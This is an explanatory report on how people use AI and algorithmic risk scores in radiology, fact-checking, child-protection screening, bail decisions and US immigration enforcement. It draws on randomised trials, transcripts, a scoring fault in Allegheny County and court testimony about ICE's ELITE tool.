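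The split would look very different if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Even if each miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would never change the decision in those cases. Radiologists who see the AI's prediction would decide all the others. So the argument for keeping the AI's and radiologists' work separate depends on errors that training or a better display might correct. In the theoretical model by Amin and colleagues, if people don't learn to use a system better, it eventually becomes accurate enough that it should decide alone, no matter how little its information overlaps with theirs.

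These calculations consider one condition at a time. An X-ray may show any of dozens of conditions, so ruling out one with AI saves little time if a radiologist must still check for the others. Radiologists may also behave differently once they know they receive only the difficult cases.

The fact-checking researchers did test such splits with real participants. They used a first round of data to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tried all five. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other statements along with the AI's probability. Withholding the probability made no significant difference.

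But when people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's probabilities than without them. A simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure. This comparison is more relevant to a court or child-protection office that can't leave decisions to a system, and it doesn't support hiding uncertain scores, although the radiology results might. An agency would need to test this with its own staff.

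Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology paper, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and humans, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar says "We're not there yet" of AI systems that could do the work of a senior trainee, and suggests that separating the roles may require independent certification bodies.

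### Objections to the radiology experiment

The AI was an academic image classifier from 2019. A newer system would probably be more accurate, which would strengthen the case for letting the AI decide alone more often. For the fact-checking task, the researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. A newer medical system might also read the clinical history. Its predictions would then overlap more with what the doctor knows, which could make double counting worse.

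The standard is a more serious weakness, because it affects the claim that the AI beat 78% of the radiologists. When the researchers used the consensus of the other participants instead of the five specialists, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them. The finding that the AI's predictions brought little average benefit depends less on the choice of standard. Under the alternatives, the predictions' effect on readings without the clinical history ranged from a 0.006 reduction in error to a 0.019 increase. Every version relies on expert opinion, so a mistake that most experts share counts as correct, and an AI that avoids it loses credit.

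Participants also knew that these were old cases and that no patient would be harmed by an error, but they showed little sign of carelessness. They disagreed with the specialists about 19% of the time, as often as the radiologists who first read the cases in clinical practice, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The setup also resembled the screens many radiologists normally use to work remotely. However, participants did not face the threat of a lawsuit or complaint, which could make a doctor more reluctant to overrule a documented AI warning.

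About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before, but they had little practice with this one. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected the AI's finding on 30% of the scans it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Practice evidently changes how often doctors follow a system, but the figures can't show whether they learned when it was right or just became more deferential. The AI also gave only a yes or a no, so the study can't show whether doctors learn to weigh a probability.

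How far the findings apply to public officials depends largely on what information the officials have that the system lacks. The radiologists and the AI used the same image, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. That risk is smaller for a call screener who weighs a new allegation against a score based on the family's history. In some public agencies, assistance did improve decisions.

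## Randomised trials in child protection and bail courts

Four American trials, three in child-protection agencies and one in a bail court, gave officials a score for a random selection of their real cases. Because the selection was random, later differences between cases with and without a score measure the effect of access to it. Two of the child-protection trials found that children fared better when officials had the score, the third was too weak to show whether they did, and the bail trial found no gain in the judge's accuracy.

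### Screening teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children reported to the child-protection agency of a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports and agreed on which families to investigate, about 30% of the total. After reading out the allegation, they looked up the family in the tool. For some families it showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the household's highest score most prominent, and for the others it showed no score. Families reported again stayed in the same group.

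The score, like Douglas County's, ranks children by their predicted chance of entering foster care and leaves out the new allegation. Workers could look up nearly all of the family history behind it themselves. In training, they saw examples of why they shouldn't decide a case on the score alone. For instance, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score.

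The screen also showed how often children at each score had entered care, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The teams could see these probabilities but appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score, which they wrote in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Their "harm index" averages six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, such as injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented. They counted visits starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation may itself lead to a doctor's visit. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

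| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 | −0.071 to 0.003 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| Children reported again | 61.2% | −1.8 points | −5.7 to 2.1 |
| Children removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −1.2 to 1.7 |

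Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the interval runs from a 43% drop to a 2% rise. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, while total hospital visits hardly changed, so families don't seem to have simply stopped seeking care.

A small number of children account for the result. About 2,600 children were in the group with the score, so an average fall of 0.05 standard deviations adds up to about 130. Roughly 20 fewer of them than expected ended up in the worst 1%, where the index ran from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If those 20 or so children would otherwise have averaged about six standard deviations above the mean, they account for the whole effect.

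The researchers also had some freedom in choosing what to measure. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists dozens of outcomes. They added detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They had not specified the index or the analysis of the worst 1% in advance. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

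Investigations may also have shifted from families without a score to families with one, which would make the score look better than it was. Families without a score did no worse on days when more of the other families had one, but this test was imprecise.

### Better choices without following the score

Showing teams the score did not lead them to investigate more of the children who scored high, which would have been the simplest way for it to help. At every score, the investigation rate was about the same whether or not the team could see the score, and the total number of investigations did not change. Grimon and Mills point out that the allegation and the law often determine whether a team investigates, and that the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

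Even so, the teams seem to have chosen better with the score. The main evidence comes from the children they turned away. No investigator visited after those reports, so the children's later hospital visits give an idea of how much danger they had been in. Before the teams decided, the groups with and without the score faced the same danger on average. If the score had not affected the teams' choices, the children turned away should have fared equally badly in both groups. With the score, their harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The teams turned away the same share of children in both groups, which implies that the score led them to investigate some of the children in most danger whom they would otherwise have turned away.

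Other findings are consistent with this. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Among the quarter of children with the highest scores, teams without the score tended to investigate those with less recent hospital-recorded harm. Teams that could see the score did not show this tendency, even though the score contained no medical information. Children who scored 20 and were still turned away had a harm index nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above when it had (p = 0.070).

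The teams' notes suggest how the discussions changed. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "now" (p = 0.039). Some of the first change may be clerical, since a tool that lists a score for each child encourages the note-taker to write about each child. The second change is more interesting because a score can prompt a team to ask what has changed since earlier reports. Two families can both score 18 because of the same old reports, even though in one the parent is now sober and in the other a violent partner has just moved in.

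The reduction in harm came almost entirely from difficult reports, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. However, Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect by reminding workers to consider the history.

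The size of the effect is harder to explain. If the score helped only through investigations, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations across all children means a fall of 0.17 for each child investigated, beyond what investigations achieve without a score. If the score changed which child was investigated in one investigation out of five, each change would have prevented harm of about 0.8 standard deviations. By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index only 0.46 higher than the rest. The teams may have caught a few children in extreme danger, but the estimate could also be too high.

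To estimate whether the children would have done even better if the teams had obeyed the score, Grimon and Mills compared the teams' decisions with a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm to children whom only the workers investigated, which favours the rule. They tried a range of possible benefits for children whom only the rule would investigate. At realistic values, the teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was not significant. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than this estimate supports. Still, the comparison gives an agency little reason to force its workers to follow the score.

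### Northampton and Douglas Counties

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, officials did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

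Fewer reports are a good but ambiguous sign. Extra foster care placements could reduce reports without helping the children, because they separate children from the parents whom callers would have reported. Services could increase reports, because they bring families into contact with more professionals, many of whom must by law report their suspicions. Grimon and Mills also treat repeat reports as a noisy measure. In Colorado, repeat reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5% when the score was available, and those from school staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

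A year-long randomised trial began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. According to Grimon and Mills's summary, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in 2022 that team discussions were slightly shorter and that there was some change in investigation rates. The trial could not reliably detect effects on what happened to the children afterwards, partly because of the pandemic.

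Its method of assignment was another reason. Chance determined whether a team had the tool on a given day, so a family could switch groups if someone reported it again. If each report had an even chance of coming with a score, a family with three reports would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one score. Over time, most families in the "no score" group would have had a score too, which would make the two groups' later outcomes hard to tell apart. The other Colorado trial avoided this by keeping each family in its original group.

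The child-protection trials are not fully independent tests of the idea, because the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand, built the tools in both Colorado trials. The group announced in *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021) that Northampton County had hired it to build a tool as well.

### A judge in Dane County

The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested explicit recommendations. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which gave risk scores and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The tool also produced a recommendation when the judge did not see it, so they could measure how seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decisions.

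| The tool's recommendation | Judge required cash bail, recommendation hidden | Judge required cash bail, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's agreement with the advice rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), with increases both when the advice favoured cash bail and when it did not. The overall rate of cash bail stayed almost the same, as the overall rate of investigation did in Colorado. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions did not become more accurate.

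A change of this size can't improve accuracy much. If the advice altered 5.6 decisions in 100, and 60% of those changes were for the better, the judge would make about one fewer error per 100 cases. A trial with under 2,000 cases can't reliably detect a difference that small. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a small improvement, though it is good evidence against a large one.

### Selective labels

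Measuring whether the judge became more accurate is difficult because nobody learns whether a defendant who got cash bail would have come to court on a signature bond. This *selective labels problem* also limits the feedback officials get on their own decisions. Looking only at observed outcomes can mislead, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will have an excellent record among those released, even if many others could have been released safely.

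Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the *change* in errors. In each group, let *M* be the number of people who get a signature bond and miss court, and *A* the number who get one and appear. Let *K* be the number in the whole group who would appear if they all got signature bonds. The judge makes *M* errors by being too lenient and *K* − *A* by being too strict, so

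total errors = *M* + *K* − *A*

Nobody knows *K*, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives 750 in each a signature bond. Without advice, 600 of the 750 appear and 150 miss court, while with advice, 615 appear and 135 miss court. The advice prevented 15 errors of leniency and 15 of strictness, or 30 in all, whether *K* is 760 or 800.

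The method works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the decision the researchers analyse. The judge in Dane County could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led the judge to add such conditions, more defendants might come to court even though the judge had become no better at deciding whom to release.

Judging the recommendation on its own is harder because the trial had no group in which the tool decided, so the researchers could only put limits on its performance. In 284 cases, a judge who had not seen the tool's recommendation made a different decision. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome is known. The outcome is unknown in the other 89. If at least 143 of the 195 defendants came to court, the tool would have made more errors than the judge, even if all 89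 of the others would have appeared.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used limits of this kind and found that the recommendation alone did significantly worse than the judge, with or without advice, for missed court dates and new violent crime. It erred mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Following it more closely would therefore not have helped this judge. A language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from October 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The version published in a journal in 2025 reaches the same conclusions.

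The Colorado trial handles the missing outcomes differently, by using hospital records that cover every child, whatever the team decided. Researchers can therefore compare total harm without labelling any decision right or wrong. They still don't know what would have happened to each child under the other decision. If a child is safe after an investigation, researchers can't tell from the records whether the visit protected the child or was unnecessary.

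### Racial disparities

Critics of these tools fear that a score trained on past decisions will repeat past prejudices in new decisions. None of the evidence from the child-protection trials shows this, but much of that evidence is too imprecise to rule it out.

In Colorado, teams that could not see the score investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. The gap was widest among children in the lower half of the scores, at about 43 points in Grimon and Mills's regression (they give 60 in the text). That gap nearly vanished when teams could see the score. A low score may have led workers to reconsider a first impression.

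However, only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The agency's files gave no race for many others, and the main analysis counts them as white. When the researchers filled in race from hospital records, the reduction shrank by almost half and was no longer significant. It was also not significant in the preregistered version of the analysis, or when Black children at all scores were analysed together.

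The gaps in later harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off children narrowed by 55% to 82%. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own. Earlier drafts reported that the four changes were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that result because of a software error.

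They also estimate that a rule based on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated unaided. Workers' discretion seems to have limited this disparity, while the score reduced another. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score in Northampton County widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

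### Two routes to a benefit

| | Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials saw | Score from 1 to 20, with past removal rates | Risk score with case records | Score from 1 to 20 | Risk scores and a recommendation |
| Who decided | Teams of about five | Supervisors | Teams | One judge |
| Outcomes measured | Hospital visits | Placements, services and later reports | Discussion time and investigation rates | Missed court dates and new crimes |
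| Main result | Less harm, same number of investigations | More action at the highest scores, fewer later reports | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigations | More agreement, same accuracy |

In the Colorado county, the score seems to have helped workers choose better among families with similar scores. In Northampton County, it led workers to take more action on the families with the highest scores. Several differences between the trials could explain why the results differed.

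The Colorado teams chose whom to investigate, under laws that often made the allegation decisive, while the supervisors in Northampton County chose which cases to look at more closely. The Colorado investigators who later visited did not normally see the score. A family's history may be more useful for the supervisors' choice, because a supervisor can examine the current facts before the agency does anything drastic.

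The agencies also differed in whether they did more overall. In Colorado the number of investigations stayed level, so any benefit had to come from better choices about which cases to investigate. In Northampton County, placements and services rose at the top and changed little elsewhere, so they rose overall. Some of the benefit there may have come from this increase, which a county without spare foster homes or staff might not be able to repeat.

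The two routes may also overlap more than they appear to. Supervisors in Northampton County could have become better at choosing among high-scoring children as well as acting on more of them. The Colorado estimate for removals is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly half. The estimate for repeat reports is compatible with a fall of five points.

Both child-protection results fit the idea that a score is most useful to people who have information it leaves out. The Colorado workers had the new allegation and knew that the score didn't include it, whereas the radiologists had read the same image as their AI. Grimon and Mills argue that limiting the tool's information may have been an advantage for this reason. But separate information is evidently not enough, because the judge in Dane County also heard things in court that the nine factors in the Public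 Safety Assessment don't cover, and still did no better with the advice. A recommendation may also prompt less discussion than a bare score, and a judge deciding alone has no colleagues to discuss it with, but no trial has compared these arrangements directly.

### What access cannot reveal about each score

All four trials randomised whether officials saw the tool's output, but not the output itself. The comparison therefore shows what happened when a team could see that a family scored 17, but not whether the team would have acted differently if the score had been 12, or whether it gave the 17 the right weight.

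Researchers can split a trial by score, because the tool calculates scores for both groups. But with 4,681 children and 20 score levels, each level has about 234 children on average, and the score was shown for roughly half of them. If only 1.5% of children whose scores were not shown suffer extreme harm, that is one or two children at an average level. Estimates for single levels are therefore imprecise, and the striking difference among turned-away children who scored 20 could still be due to chance.

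Even a much larger trial would mix the effect of the score with the effect of having a tool at all. Grimon and Mills tried to separate the two by looking at the 11% of children in the score group whose score was temporarily unavailable when the team looked it up. These children fared no better than those in the group without scores, which suggests that the score itself mattered. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.10, which includes the full benefit of −0.05 found in the main analysis.

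A trial could test whether staff use the weights by showing some teams the exact score, others a broad band, and others only a reminder to check the family's history. If the reminder worked as well as the score, the agency would know that its staff were not using the weights. To learn whether staff should investigate more often at a score of 17, the agency would also have to vary the decision, for example by investigating a random sample of the families with that score whom teams had found hardest to decide about.

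## Records and case reports from systems in use

Recordings of officials at work can show what a team did when it saw a particular score, which the trials could not. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county introduced its risk-scoring tool. The meetings covered 207 reports of maltreatment, and teams were randomly assigned to have access to the score or not.

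### What caseworkers said about the scores

Each team first reviewed the family's history and the new report, then reached a provisional view. Teams with access to the score then opened it and made a final decision. The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal from home at every score, but the caseworkers in the transcripts discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

When the score matched a team's view, the caseworkers noted that it made sense and went on to the next family, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning it. When the score differed from the team's view, the team usually looked for a reason the tool was wrong. One team turned away a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

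A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had turned away an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues reviewing that referral and proposed a single investigation.

A team that accepts every score it agrees with and explains away the rest will make the same decisions as it would without the tool, but with more confidence. Some of the explanations were sound, such as that a score leaves out a newly reported injury. Others came from mistaken ideas about the tool. Some caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use those records. A team that thought the score already included a parent's conviction would therefore have failed to consider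 it as additional evidence.

The caseworkers had three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the material or did not know what the scores meant.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their result does not rule out a strong one. The 95% interval calculated from their standard error includes odds of an investigation three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even a clear link would not have proved that scores influenced decisions, because a team that never saw the score could still investigate families with long histories more often. The discussions are better evidence because they show that teams formed a view before seeing the score and usually kept it afterwards.

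Transcripts can still miss subtle effects. In the other Colorado county, teams with the score seem to have chosen better, even though they investigated about as often at each score as teams without it. The Douglas County caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and they had only just started using the tool.

### When it makes sense to ignore a middling score

Caseworkers complained most about scores in the middle. One team that could not decide about a family saw a score of 8 and took it as a sign of the same uncertainty. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless.

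By Bayes' rule, a score deserves little attention if it barely changes the odds. This happens when a family's predicted risk is close to the average, because the score's likelihood ratio is then close to 1. On this scale, the average risk corresponds to a score above the midpoint, because a small group at the top has a much higher risk than everyone else. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, while those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

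Suppose the average risk of removal is 8% and children who score 8 have a 4% risk. The likelihood ratio for that score is then about 0.48, so a team that had put the chance at 25% from the new allegation alone should lower it to about 14%. If the office investigates above 20%, the score changes the decision from investigating to not investigating. The undecided team that saw an 8 may therefore have ignored useful evidence because it read a rank as a probability of about 50%.

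However, the team had already read the family's history, so if it had taken that history fully into account, it could ignore the score without losing anything. The same would be true of a score of 1 or 20, so this reasoning can't justify paying attention only to extreme scores. An unexpected 20 might still be a good reason to check whether the team had overlooked something.

Ignoring a score also makes sense when no score could change the decision, for instance when the law requires an investigation. But when a team is undecided, even weak evidence may be enough to change its decision. Treating scores of 10 and 12 alike does little harm because, as Eiermann and colleagues note, the predicted rates differ only moderately in that part of the scale.

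### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County caused staff to see wrong scores for real families, something no agency could ethically do as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how call screeners responded. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model treated parts of some families' histories as blank. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the correct records. When the researchers later recalculated the scores, they found that most of those the screeners had seen were right or nearly right.

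The tool labelled reports at or above its threshold of 18 "mandatory", so turning them away took a supervisor's approval.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when it was correct or too high | about 30% |

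The figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues show that screeners were not just following the tool's score, but they don't show that screeners noticed its errors. The paper concludes that screeners were often able to identify and correct the tool's mistakes, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that screeners judged families by their files. If two families have a displayed score of 13, and the correct score is 13 for one and 17 for the other, the second family has a more worrying history. A screener who read the file and never looked at the score would investigate that family more often.

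The extra investigations seem to have found families who needed help. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, the agency offered services to more than half of the families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Offers of services aren't an independent measure of need, because the investigators worked for the same agency and could have reacted to the same history.

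After the tool arrived, screeners continued to investigate about 45% of reports overall, but among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners investigated these families about equally often whether the displayed placement score was correct or more than 12 points too low. If seeing a high score had caused the rise, the rate should not have risen for families with wrongly low scores.

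One possible reason is that the fault could blank out only history that existed, so the worst-affected families may have had the longest files. Screeners might have investigated those families even more often if their scores had been correct. In that case, the fault did some harm that the comparison does not show.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that, among referrals with the same displayed score, screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. The gap fell to 12 points after they adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details of the referral, such as the alleged abuse. When the score was too high, screeners were only about four points less likely to investigate than when it was correct.

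Screeners thus made up for understated risk much more than for exaggerated risk. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that screeners may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. The fault may also have made understated scores easier to spot. When it erased part of a family's history, the screener could still find that history in the records, whereas there might be nothing in the file to show why a score was too high.

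### Newer staff and racial gaps

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would cope with its errors as well as those who had. Cheng and Chouldechova could test this because the county had hired new staff since 2016. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, and as junior if they had started afterwards and handled at least 300. They classed the rest as temporary.

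| Screeners | Number | Share of referrals | Rise in chance of investigation per extra point of score | Rise when the displayed score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 41% | 0.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | 1.1 points | 14.8 points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | 0.7 points | 14.0 points |

The last column covers only referrals without the mandatory label. Both columns of effects are adjusted for month, supervisor and referral details.

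Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Across the 1-to-20 scale, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones. But all three groups made up for low scores to about the same extent, so experience without the tool doesn't seem to have been necessary for doing so. These screeners had started within the tool's first few years, when they could still learn from colleagues who had worked without it, so later recruits might do worse.

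Senior screeners also investigated more families at every score. For a score of 13, the adjusted gap between senior and junior screeners was about six percentage points. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of what happened to the children, so they could not tell which group made better decisions.

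The same data show how the effects of a faulty display can look like prejudice. With the same displayed score, screeners investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. But the displayed scores were more often too high for white children, so the same displayed score did not mean the same predicted risk. Once Cheng and Chouldechova took account of whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the gap fell to 0.2 points.

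The county fixed the fault in February 2019. For the rest of that year, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral, it fell to 0.7 points and was no longer significant. This doesn't rule out racial bias. If callers are quicker to report Black families, or make more serious allegations about them, an adjustment for the allegations will hide the effect. Cheng and Chouldechova also acknowledge that the score's inputs may reflect past bias.

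### Judges who override the score

In Kentucky, judges' overrides widened a racial gap in bail decisions even though the recommendations were the same for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary of a 2019 study by Albright, the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without a money bond. Judges overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents were also more willing to follow the default for low-risk defendants. This difference could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, because white defendants would more often appear before judges who followed the default.

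People may also correct a tool's mistakes mainly in the direction that worries them. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study of recommended sentences that officials had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. The call screeners did roughly the reverse, compensating for understated risk and mostly leaving overstated risk uncorrected.

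An override can also reflect an aim that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines a risk tool used for sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had high scores largely because of their age. Such leniency looks like an error when measured by reoffending, even if the judge assessed the risk correctly.

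In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied made worse bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. By this measure, a court that banned overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the better decisions of the 10%.

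This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the tool's recommendations. That judge may have been unusually good, or the tool may have been weaker than the one Angelova and her co-authors studied. A trial with one judge can't show which explanation is right.

### The address score in immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an address tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), made by the data company Palantir. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a leaked user guide, testimony in an Oregon court case and remarks by a senior official.

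Officers using ELITE can fill a map with possible deportation targets and open a file on each one, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. According to IBTimes UK, each file shows a photograph, an identification number, a date of birth and the last known address, with a score out of 100 for the address. The guide gives the tool's purpose as "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

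It is unclear whether AI produces the score. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025), an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, describes AI that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants. The department classes this use as not high-impact. AI may therefore supply some of the addresses while a fixed rule rates them.

An ICE officer who testified in the Oregon case under the initials J.B. told the court, "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," according to The Daily Beast. He added that the person might not live there and that officers still had to do their own checks. A true probability of 100 percent would never be wrong, so his testimony suggests that the score is either overconfident or not a probability at all.

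Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes one operation from the court record. Officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn after receiving intelligence from ICE's Portland office. One officer called the complex "target rich", which, according to testimony, meant that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or an "immigration nexus". "Immigration nexus" could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including people who had since become citizens.

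Officers sent number plates to a colleague, who checked them against a database. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, also cited testimony that leads from ELITE were "generally speaking" not accurate.

None of the testimony shows that an officer treated an address scored 98 differently from one scored 77, so it offers little evidence of how officers used the confidence score. In Woodburn, the officers picked the van because of its number plate and risked being wrong about who was driving, which an address score doesn't cover. J.B. described careful checking, yet officers pursued a driver they hadn't identified, which shows that officers can know a tool's limits and still act on incomplete information. Another agent testified to verbal orders to aim for eight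 arrests a day, which would leave less time for checks.

The map may also make individuals' scores less relevant. If a complex has 100 leads, each with a true 77% chance of being current, about 77 of those people live there. An agency could then correctly expect many of its targets to be there, but an officer watching the car park would have no better idea whether a particular driver was one of them.

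ICE gives a much more favourable account of the results. At a border security conference in May 2026, ICE official Matthew Elliston said that Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%, according to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026), which relied on 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. Elliston also said that work that once took hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes.

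An increase of this size could mean that officers use the score well. If they visit only addresses with high scores, they will find more of the people they look for, even if the agency's address data are no better than before. But the rate would also rise if ICE switched to people who are easier to find, or if it began to count others officers came across nearby. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without the number of attempts and a definition of success. The figure also doesn't show how many people officers stopped by mistake.

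Critics draw broader conclusions than the documents support. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that relying on confidence scores raises basic questions about warrants and probable cause. The outlet's article on the Oregon case describes the system as closer to sorting a whole population than to individual law enforcement. The EFF, a digital rights group, sees the tool as the first evidence that its warnings about merging government databases have come true. These concerns about how such a tool could work are reasonable, but they don't establish that a particular score led to a particular arrest.

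The court didn't establish this either. In February 2026 Kasubhai barred ICE from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer first finds probable cause to believe that the person is likely to escape before the officer can get one. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order concerns officers' failure to judge whether each person was likely to escape, and they could have failed to do so even if ELITE was highly accurate.

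The content of officers' training on the score is also still largely unknown. 404 Media reports that the legal group Just Futures Law has sued for contracts, communications and training material about ICE's Palantir systems.

### Face searches that ended in arrests

According to Biometric Update, an officer also photographed the lead plaintiff in the Oregon case, whom the court calls M-J-M-A-, and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces with government records. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether it was her. A search with a second photograph returned someone else.

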